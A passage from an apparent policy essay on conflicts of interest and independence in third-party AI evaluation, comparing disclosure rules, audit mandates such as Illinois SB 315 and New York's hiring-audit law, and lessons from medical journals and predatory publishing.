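An accreditor could let newcomers prove themselves with planted-flaw tests instead of years of experience. It could also approve them for narrow tasks, since a small team of biologists might be excellent at testing whether a model helps with pathogens but not know how to audit a company's security. A randomised trial in food safety inspection, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent, so pairing new evaluators with experienced ones might also help.

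The paperwork should be light enough for a small organisation to manage. The DOAJ's clean-up removed only 15% of Norway's journals, well below the average. Frantsvåg notes that none of the removed journals appear to have belonged to the publishing services that large Norwegian institutions run to help small journals with technical work. A similar service for AI evaluators could handle secure computing and legal agreements, which have little to do with how well someone can test a model but could easily keep a good team of five out of the field.

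## Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules

Accreditation changes who may evaluate. Disclosure is a cheaper safeguard that tells readers who pays the evaluator without changing the arrangement. An evaluator may take a fee from a developer or hire the developer's former staff as long as it says so, and readers decide how much to trust the report. Most rules combine disclosure with recusal, where a person with a serious conflict of interest takes no part in the work.

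### What medical journals require

Medicine has relied on disclosure for decades because drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes rules that thousands of journals say they follow. On a standard form, each author must list all support for the study itself, however long ago they received it. They must also list other relationships from the past 36 months, including grants, consulting and lecture fees, travel costs, shares, seats on advisory boards and gifts of equipment.

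Because of the look-back period, a consultant who ends a contract just before submitting a paper must still disclose it. Some journals set a longer period, such as 48 months at *PNAS*. The ICMJE form also covers any organisation whose interests the paper might affect, so an author who advises a rival drug maker must declare that too.

These rules depend on authors telling the truth. In 2018, reporters from ProPublica and *The New York Times* found that José Baselga, chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, had failed to disclose millions of dollars in company payments in dozens of articles. He resigned within days. The reporters could check his statements because American law makes drug and device companies report their payments to doctors in a public database. AI has no such database for payments to evaluators, so outsiders usually have only the evaluator's account. Transluce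 partly addresses this by requiring developers to disclose any evaluation they have paid it to do.

### What AEF-1 requires

The nearest equivalent for AI is AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio helped write AEF-1, so evaluators wrote the rules for their own work. Professions often start by writing their own rules, but it is a reason to look closely at what the rules leave out.

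AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. These are its main requirements on independence:

- The developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2).
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and apply it (section 2.3).
- The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4). This includes any stake in the evaluator that a competitor of the developer holds, and any evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.
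- The evaluator must have autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

AEF-1 also covers payment that depends on the result. It ends with a checklist that restates its requirements as questions, which METR answered for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

AEF-1 forbids control by the developer but requires only disclosure of stakes held by competitors. Evaluators' own policies also require recusal. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation. Transluce does the same and also counts significant interests held by a spouse or dependent.

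METR says it removes conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The reasonable-outsider test in its policy is sensible because it depends on how a conflict looks to readers rather than on whether the evaluator feels biased. METR could describe a conflict to a few dozen outsiders and ask whether they would trust the assessment less, instead of making that judgment itself.

The requirement for autonomy over presentation is harder to meet when the developer can stop publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the top that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It adds that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. This disclosure is more informative than a general claim of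 independence, but readers see it only if the developer allows publication. If a developer vetoed one review in three, every published review would still truthfully report no veto.

Medical editors faced the same problem when companies withheld the results of trials. Since 2005 the ICMJE has required researchers to register a trial publicly before the first patient enrols, so that others can tell when results are missing. Evaluators could likewise announce each assessment when they begin it. METR expects different terms in future work with Anthropic, but public registration would still help with other developers and evaluators.

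### The September 2026 letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with well over 100 signatories, is stricter than AEF-1 in several ways. It would bar frontier companies from owning or governing their embedded evaluators, and bar those evaluators from doing "other significant commercial business" with them. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any reward that depends on their findings. Companies could redact a report only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

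Accenture sells and installs Claude for other companies, so it does not appear to meet the condition on commercial business. Disclosure could not fix this, because under the letter some relationships are incompatible with the job. But the letter is not binding on its own, and Anthropic announced the Accenture deal the same month.

The letter also asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Publishing these disagreements may help readers more than a list of conflicts of interest, because readers can see which conclusions depend on judgement.

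### Gaps in AEF-1

In November, Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the industry and its investors, and people involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) then complained that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, compared with about one for the ICMJE's policy, and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest outside AI. The comparison of length is unfair because AEF-1 also covers access, resources and methods. His complaint about the literature is better founded, as his examples show.

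He imagines Andy, who starts an AI company with his father's money, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to set up an evaluator funded by his father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Andy also worries that the company will not invite him back if he is harsh. He writes a favourable report and takes the job.

Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this. That may be true, but section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. A job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly relevant, so Andy would have to report it. If he were less than honest, though, he could answer "No" to each narrow question without lying, and a reader might take the completed checklist as evidence that he had no conflicts.

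**Recent employment and job offers.** The checklist's employment question covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman found that METR answered "No" to it in its November assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. He learned about the discussions from METR's own disclosures, so METR met the general duty to disclose conflicts even though the employment question didn't cover this one.

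His other examples concern researchers' earlier work for OpenAI. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card before co-writing a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. A 36-month look-back like the ICMJE's would probably have covered both. Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding, and a former employee may be a tougher critic than a stranger. But the Forum could easily add a look-back period, and it has no good reason not to.

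**Stakes held by competitors.** Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars financial control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed the stake. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which assessed OpenAI and received investment from Anthropic, though he acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over it. AEF-1 may not apply to Goodfire's work, which is mostly technical help. Still, the gap could produce reports that are too harsh as easily as ones that are too kind. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat ties to a competing company as relevant when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

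Transluce's recusal rule, which it wrote to be consistent with AEF-1, covers a spouse's shares but not those of a sister or a close friend. Friendships also create conflicts when no one owns shares. METR discloses in general terms that its staff have social ties to AI companies, but not whether the people with those ties worked on a particular report. Naming every friendship would be intrusive, but METR could state how many of a report's evaluators had close ties to the developer's staff and whether any of those evaluators led the work.

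Disclosing that an evaluator hopes a developer will invite it back is almost useless, because nearly all evaluators hope for this. The same disclosure could appear in every report, and readers would not learn which reports to doubt. The solution has to come from the terms of access. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict them once the evaluator finds something worrying. This does not protect the evaluator's access for future reviews. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but it does not say how an evaluator would keep its access.

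Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator with enough access. They studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and models it needed. Evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues count a grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but free computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can usually withdraw them. An evaluator could also disclose which resources the developer could withdraw, and how quickly.

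A donor who owns shares in a developer is not the developer, so section 2.2 does not apply. The general duty in section 2.4 might apply, but an evaluator cannot disclose holdings it does not know about. Transluce's revenue figures cover developers' employees but not outside investors who donate. When accepting gifts, evaluators could ask large donors about their stakes in AI companies and publish the answers in broad ranges.

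The best defence of AEF-1 is that it sets only minimum conditions. The Forum's letter says the same of its own list and calls for "far more work" beyond AEF-1. This is reasonable for a first version, but it would be less so if a company or regulator began to accept a completed checklist as proof of independence, because evaluators would then, in effect, be compiling their own approved list.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

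A missing disclosure has already damaged trust in FrontierMath, a well-known AI benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems private so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch revised the FrontierMath paper to say that OpenAI had supported the work.

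Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch had not known that OpenAI was funding the work. A contractor for Epoch complained publicly in January 2025, and it also emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Nobody has shown that it broke this agreement, but outsiders could not check.

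Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 to test whether a model did equally well on problems whose solutions its developer had never seen. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 itself, giving readers a result from someone other than the company selling the model. The score was about 10%. This did not prove cheating, since the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

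The mathematicians learned of the relationship only after they had done the work. Epoch could not have told them earlier once it had signed, because it had agreed to keep quiet. An evaluator should therefore secure the right to disclose a funding relationship before it accepts the money. Disclosure also raised a suspicion that it could not settle. The withheld solutions and Epoch's own test did more to show how good the model was, which was the important question.

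### Whether disclosure corrects bias

Drug research shows how much bias can remain when sponsors are known. The standard analysis is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 60% of other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80% of sponsored ones would.

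Some of the difference between sponsored and other studies may be innocent, because companies have reason to pay for trials of products they expect to succeed. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, because sponsored studies did about as well on most of them and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment).

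A sponsor can influence a result without breaking any rule of good method, for instance by comparing its drug with a poorly chosen dose of a rival's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and found that 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. The three claims in the title cannot all be true. An AI evaluator could similarly favour its sponsor by testing a model only briefly or choosing tasks that the model happens to be bad at.

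Disclosure made this research possible, because the reviewers needed to know who had paid for each study. It is less clear that disclosure helps someone reading a single paper. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying the funder and the quality of the design. The odds that doctors would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. Company funding reduced the doctors' confidence in well-designed and badly designed trials by similar amounts, so disclosure made them more suspicious but no better at telling good evidence from bad.

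Disclosure may not change how expert reviewers rate a paper. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which some reviewers saw the authors' ICMJE conflict-of-interest disclosures and others did not. The two groups gave papers similar ratings, even when the authors had commercial conflicts.

Disclosure can also lead advisers to give worse advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they had seen only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely sent each volunteer a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. The researchers told some volunteers about this conflict of interest.

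Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 if the conflict was kept secret and $24 if the volunteers knew about it. The volunteers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra $4. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to $18 and became less accurate. Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the volunteers to discount their advice, and others because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

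These advisers were strangers playing for small sums and had no reputation to protect, so the result may not carry over to METR or Apollo. They also could not refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a biasing incentive. More of them turned it down when they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved.

The best argument for disclosure is probably that it discourages evaluators from accepting money they would have to report, which may matter more than its effect on readers. But this works only for conflicts that evaluators can avoid. An evaluator can refuse a developer's grant, but it still needs access to the model it is supposed to test.

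### Readers who cannot rerun the assessment

Readers can learn from a disclosure that a verdict may be biased, but not by how much. Suppose 20% of new models have a dangerous flaw. An unbiased evaluator clears 10% of the flawed models and 90% of the sound ones, so about 3% of the models it clears are flawed. A biased evaluator clears 40% of the flawed models and 95% of the sound ones, so nearly 10% of the models it clears are flawed. A reader who knows only that the evaluator has a conflict of interest cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

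Medicine has thousands of studies from which to estimate how much to discount findings with a disclosed conflict of interest, though the average may be wrong for any one paper. AI evaluation has no comparable body of evidence. Tests with deliberately planted flaws could provide some by measuring how often a particular evaluator misses problems when an important client is involved.

The same conflict can make a negative finding more believable. In the example, a model has a 69% chance of being flawed if the unbiased evaluator fails it and a 75% chance if the biased evaluator does, because the biased evaluator rarely fails a sound model. Readers should therefore not dismiss everything from an evaluator with ties to a developer, but they should be most careful with reassuring findings that depend heavily on judgement.

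Many findings about frontier models are hard to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If she is right, an evaluator with no conflicts could still be wrong, and readers could not tell from its conflict-of-interest statement.

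Disclosing how evidence was handled can help more. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's October assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers still could not judge that evidence, but a regulator with the power to see it would know what to ask for first.

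## What the users of a verdict demand

Disclosure helps only people who read the report it appears in. Many people who rely on a verdict check only that it exists. A promotion committee may count a candidate's papers, and a purchasing department may ask only whether a supplier has a safety certificate. With such users, an author or company gains as much from a lax judge's verdict as from a strict judge's, usually for less money and trouble.

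Suppose a university pays its staff $1,000 per paper, and a journal that accepts everything charges $178, the average fee that Shen and Björk estimated. If the only risk is that someone reads the paper and cancels the bonus, the author profits on average unless the chance of that is above 82%. If an author who is caught also loses pay or standing worth $4,000, the break-even chance falls to about 16%. Users therefore need to read only some of the papers, but they must act on what they find.

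### Rewards for counting papers

Chinese universities ran the best-documented bonus schemes. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities and found payments of $30 to $165,000 per paper. The schemes covered journals indexed in Web of Science, which ruled out obvious sham journals, but a weak paper in an indexed journal could still earn a lot. This helps explain why paper mills tried so hard to get into Hindawi's special issues. In February 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop paying bonuses per paper.

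South Africa's government pays the university instead, at roughly 100,000 rand for each paper in a journal on its accredited lists. Mouton and Valentine (2017), in *The extent of South African authored articles in predatory journals*, found 4,246 South African papers from 2005 to 2014 in 48 journals that they classed as probably or possibly predatory. They started from Beall's list, which is flawed, but then examined the journals themselves. The ministry did not need to read the papers, because a journal's accreditation was enough to release the money.

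From 2010 India's University Grants Commission, which regulates universities, gave academics points toward promotion for each paper they published. It later restricted the points to journals on an approved list, but let universities nominate titles. Patwardhan and colleagues (2018) examined a sample of the nominated journals and judged 88% of them low quality. The commission removed 4,305 titles in May 2018. The universities had an interest in their own staff's promotions, so they were poor judges of which journals should count.

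Rich countries have the same problem on a smaller scale. Pyne (2017), an economist at a small Canadian business school, found that most of its research faculty had published in journals on Beall's list. These papers brought larger financial rewards than many papers in sounder journals, and faculty who had published them were more likely to have won internal research awards. This is a correlation at one school, but it is hard to see how a committee that read the papers would have produced it.

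### Deceived authors and knowing ones

The Nigerian biologist whose complaint prompted Bohannon's test had been deceived, at least about the fee. Some other authors knew what they were paying for. In *Why do authors publish in predatory journals?*, Kurt (2018) asked authors why they had published in journals on Beall's list. Some said they would have gone elsewhere had they known the journal's reputation. Others felt pressed to publish quickly, lacked guidance on how to do research, or expected Western journals to be prejudiced against them. Some said they would use the same journal again as long as their institution recognised it.

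Surveys cannot measure these groups reliably, because an author who knowingly bought an acceptance has reason to claim ignorance. The InterAcademy Partnership (2022), a network of science academies, surveyed more than 1,800 researchers worldwide and found that about a quarter had used a predatory journal or conference or were not sure whether they had. Those who were unsure could have found out with an hour's checking, but nobody who judged their work had given them a reason to.

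Mills and Inouye (2021) compared 16 studies of such authors and concluded that assuming they are naive is a mistake. Many were responding sensibly to the rules of their institutions.

### Changing what counts

Norway tried to keep counting publications while making the count harder to game. Since the mid-2000s, panels of researchers have sorted journals into levels. An article earned the author's university one point at level 1, three at level 2 (reserved for the leading journals), and none at level 0. The points decided only a small part of a university's budget. In 2021 the journal register added a "level X" for doubtful journals, on which researchers are invited to comment before a decision is made. MDPI's *Sustainability* was moved down to level 0 in 2023.

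The evidence on whether such formulas damage research is mixed. Danish researchers who evaluated the Norwegian system in 2014 found that output had grown a great deal while citation impact had stayed about the same. Australia had earlier tied some funding to a count of publications with no levels. Butler (2003) found that Australia's share of the world's papers rose by a quarter while its citation impact fell behind other countries', and blamed the formula. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) reanalysed the case and disputed the decline. Counting clearly seems to produce more papers, but it is less certain how much worse they are.

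Finland's Publication Forum, which ranks journals on a similar scale, went much further than Norway. In December 2024 it decided to move 271 journals to level 0, 193 published by MDPI and 78 by Frontiers. It objected to journals that use author fees to increase their output while spending as little time as possible on editing and checking. Finland's education ministry distributes about 14% of universities' core funding according to their publications, and an article at level 0 counts for a tenth as much as one at level 1.

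A decision about 271 journals at once will have affected some that are well run, and their editors have a fair complaint. But the Forum only decided what Finland would reward with public money, which is much easier to defend than Beall's accusations were. Finnish authors can still publish in these journals if they think the readership is worth it.

Finnish authors are too few for their choices to show clearly in MDPI's worldwide output. The clearest effects on journals came from China's Early Warning List and the Web of Science removals, after which one MDPI journal lost most of its output. In both cases, many universities changed what they would accept at the same time, so authors could not simply find a more tolerant employer.

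Other reforms try to stop the counting of publications. Since 2010 Germany's main research funder has limited the number of publications an applicant may list, originally to five. Britain's national research assessment has expert panels grade a limited selection of each university's work. The 2021 round covered 185,594 outputs and cost an estimated £471 million, or about £2,500 per output, though this also paid for assessing other things, such as the research's effects outside universities. Norway has since removed publication points from its funding formula.

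These reforms make a junk paper worth less to its author, because including it means leaving out something better. They are expensive because there are so many papers. There are few enough AI assessments that a regulator could read them all, if it has staff who can understand them.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first American law to create broad demand for AI audits. Passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, it covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

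The auditor's main task is to calculate "impact ratios" by sex and by race or ethnicity. A group's ratio is the share of its candidates that the tool selects, divided by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and may keep using the tool.

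For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law requiring these audits and notices applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no such tool, has concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

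Employers had an incentive not to post their results. An employer that posts a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. One that posts nothing risks fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use counted separately. Those fines could add up if they were imposed, but the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had received two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

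The law also leaves room for opinion shopping. The employer or the software's vendor picks and pays the auditor, and the employer has to publish only its most recent audit, so a second audit can replace a disappointing first one. Auditors also have some discretion over the numbers. For instance, they can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and can use test data if there is too little from real candidates. The cheapest opinion to shop for is a lawyer's view that the law does not apply, which means the employer doesn't need an auditor.

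Lam, Davidovic and colleagues work with BABL AI, a company that carries out algorithm audits. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), they complain that most audit laws and proposals concentrate on the auditor's independence and give little guidance on how to do the work or check its quality, so auditors are "left to their own devices". They expect quality to vary as a result.

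Lam and colleagues propose an audit against published criteria, each specific enough for an auditor to give a clear answer. They prefer the auditor to check evidence the company produced instead of running the tests, since people who run tests are not well placed to judge their own rigour. That is a reasonable point about independence, but this arrangement also makes the audit cheaper and, as they accept, easier to turn into a rubber stamp.

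### Illinois, the EU and the White House

Frontier developers now face demands for outside assessment under state law, a European code and a political pledge. Under all three, as in New York, the company chooses its own assessor.

| Rule | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the company must publish | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employer or software vendor | Employer or vendor | Summary of the latest audit | Nothing under the law itself |
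| Illinois' SB 315 | Developer | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | Summary and redacted report, within 30 days | No automatic penalty; the attorney general can sue over a violation |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Evaluation terms do not specify | Summary of its own safety report, where needed to reduce risk | Developer must weigh it before release; the European Commission can intervene |
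| White House accord | Company | No announced rule | No announced duty | Board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

The Illinois law, SB 315, has the most detailed terms. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. Each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

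The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) protects better against a bought verdict than New York's law does. The developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. That would presumably stop Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, from auditing Anthropic. It would not stop Goodfire from auditing OpenAI, because the Act, like AEF-1, does not cover stakes that a developer's rival holds in the auditor. The Act also does not define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether Accenture has one in Anthropic through its business of selling and installing Claude.

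The audit report must name the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the method. The lead auditor must sign it, which puts a named person's reputation at stake. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These limits make sense for secrets such as model weights, but if applied broadly, they could leave the auditor with no working papers for anyone to inspect later.

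The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them where it safely can. It also sends the redacted version to the state, so the officials who receive the report may know little more than the public does. An official who cannot see the evidence is likely to check only that the report exists.

The law doesn't penalize a developer for receiving a bad audit report. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the law if it fails to commission an audit or doesn't comply with its own framework, so an auditor who describes a serious breach of the framework gives the attorney general grounds to act. For the smallest developer the law covers, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue.

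The standard itself is thin. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants wrote the established standards of that name for financial statements. Auditors must also have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, a requirement an accounting firm might meet by hiring a consultant. No organization accredits the auditors. The developer also writes the framework it is audited against. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover, such as how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer set the thresholds. An honest auditor could therefore confirm full compliance with a framework that is far too permissive.

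The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring tests of models. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, or prove compliance some other way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories must assess the most serious risks before releasing a model and go ahead only if they find those risks acceptable. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on the same site, also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model. Signatories must give them enough access, time and computing power, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

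A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. The second exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, because it avoids forcing a developer to hire a bad one, but it also gives a reluctant developer a reason to make the search unattractive to evaluators.

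To qualify under the Code, an evaluator must have expertise and good information security, and must promise to protect confidential information. The evaluator must also be "independent", but the criteria do not mention payment or conflicts of interest. The Code's requirements are stronger after a model's release. Signatories must then give enough outside evaluators free access to their most advanced models, publish how they select those evaluators, and refrain from legal action over research done in good faith. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days, so a developer that commissioned a favourable report before release could face less favourable ones afterwards.

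Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. The AI Act also allows it to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers whatever an evaluator concludes, but a damning evaluation would be an obvious reason to do so.

The White House accord has no legal force. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Duball, in *White House, major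 AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord.

The companies later accepted deadlines, agreeing at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that their board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OpenAI and Anthropic already had voluntary arrangements with outside evaluators. Any signatory without one had four weeks to find an auditor in a field with very few. Such a company could meet the deadline most easily by hiring a large consultancy it already uses.

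Under the accord, the auditor's findings at least go to directors who are supposed to act on them. This could achieve a lot inside a well-run company, but it doesn't help outsiders learn what the auditor found.

### Whether a standard has to come first

The experience of academic publishing suggests that if AI audits are mandated without a quality standard, new firms will appear that sell the cheapest audit that qualifies, much like predatory journals.

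New York's experience only partly supports this. Its law had no pass mark and weak rules on quality, yet the most visible result was a shortage of audits rather than many bad ones. Employers did not need a lenient auditor because they could go without an audit, and hardly anyone checked whether they had one. A sham judge needs customers who have to show a verdict and users who don't look closely at it. The South African and Indian rules created both, because each listed paper automatically brought money or promotion.

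Illinois will be closer to the publishing case in that companies will have to hire an auditor. It covers only a handful of famous companies, so everyone will notice if one of them has no audit. But with so few companies, journalists, rival evaluators and safety researchers will probably read every report, and an outright fake would soon be exposed. Nobody could read everything that predatory journals published. The more likely failure in Illinois is a competent, truthful audit of undemanding promises, with the important evidence redacted.

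Supporters of early mandates reply that nobody will build an evaluation firm, or train people to work in one, without some assurance of customers. The European think tank interface made this argument while the EU was drafting its Code. It wanted outside assessment to be the default, so that new organisations would have the certainty to enter the market, with an exemption only if a developer found no qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final Code has a similar exemption. The think tank also wanted the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme alongside the mandate.

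Financial auditing offers some support for the reply. American law began requiring companies that sold shares to the public to have audited accounts in 1933, before the profession had agreed on detailed auditing standards. In 1938, McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, was found to have invented about $19 million of inventory and unpaid customer bills. Its auditors had not gone to see whether the inventory existed, and the profession made such checks normal practice the next year. The standard did follow the mandate, but only after a large fraud. The mandate could also build on an existing profession, because most companies on the New York Stock Exchange were hiring auditors before the law required it. Frontier AI has much less of an auditing profession, and the failure that prompts its standards could do more harm than an accounting fraud.

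New York's experience also gives the reply a little support. BABL AI's staff developed their criteria partly by carrying out audits under Local Law 144, work they might not have had without the law. The mandate helped some auditors learn their trade, even though it did little for job applicants.

On balance, the case for mandating first is good if the mandate provides a way to raise the standard and gives someone the power to reject bad work. Finland could cut the credit for 271 journals because the Publication Forum had that power. Illinois officials can sue a developer that has no audit, but the Act gives them no explicit power to reject an auditor before the audit starts. The state could use the time before 2028 to publish guidance on what it considers a competent audit. Developers would have a strong reason to follow it, since the attorney general decides whom to sue.

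Legislators are considering firmer versions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. In Illinois, the agency that administers the state's law must report by January 2029 and can recommend changes. Officials should have a first full year of audits to read by then.

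## Taking payment and choice away from the party being judged

Under the Illinois law, a developer will still choose its own auditor and can hire a different one the next year. An obvious remedy is for someone else to choose and pay the auditor. Journals have found several ways to operate without acceptance fees. The Indian state of Gujarat has tested an arrangement for its pollution auditors that is closer to what AI would need.

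### Journals without acceptance fees

A journal can charge authors for considering a paper instead of for publishing it. Leading economics and finance journals have done so for decades, usually charging $100 to $1,000. Most rely on subscriptions for income and use the fee mainly to discourage hopeless submissions. At an author-pays journal, a submission fee would also remove the reward for leniency. In the earlier example, each review cost $200 and each publication $300. A $200 submission fee would pay for all the reviewing, so the journal could cut its APC to $300 and would gain nothing by accepting one more paper.

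Few author-pays journals have tried charging a fee at submission. *Submission Fees* (Mark Ware Consulting, 2010), a report for a group of European research agencies, found some interest among publishers, but they feared losing authors to competitors that charged nothing until acceptance.

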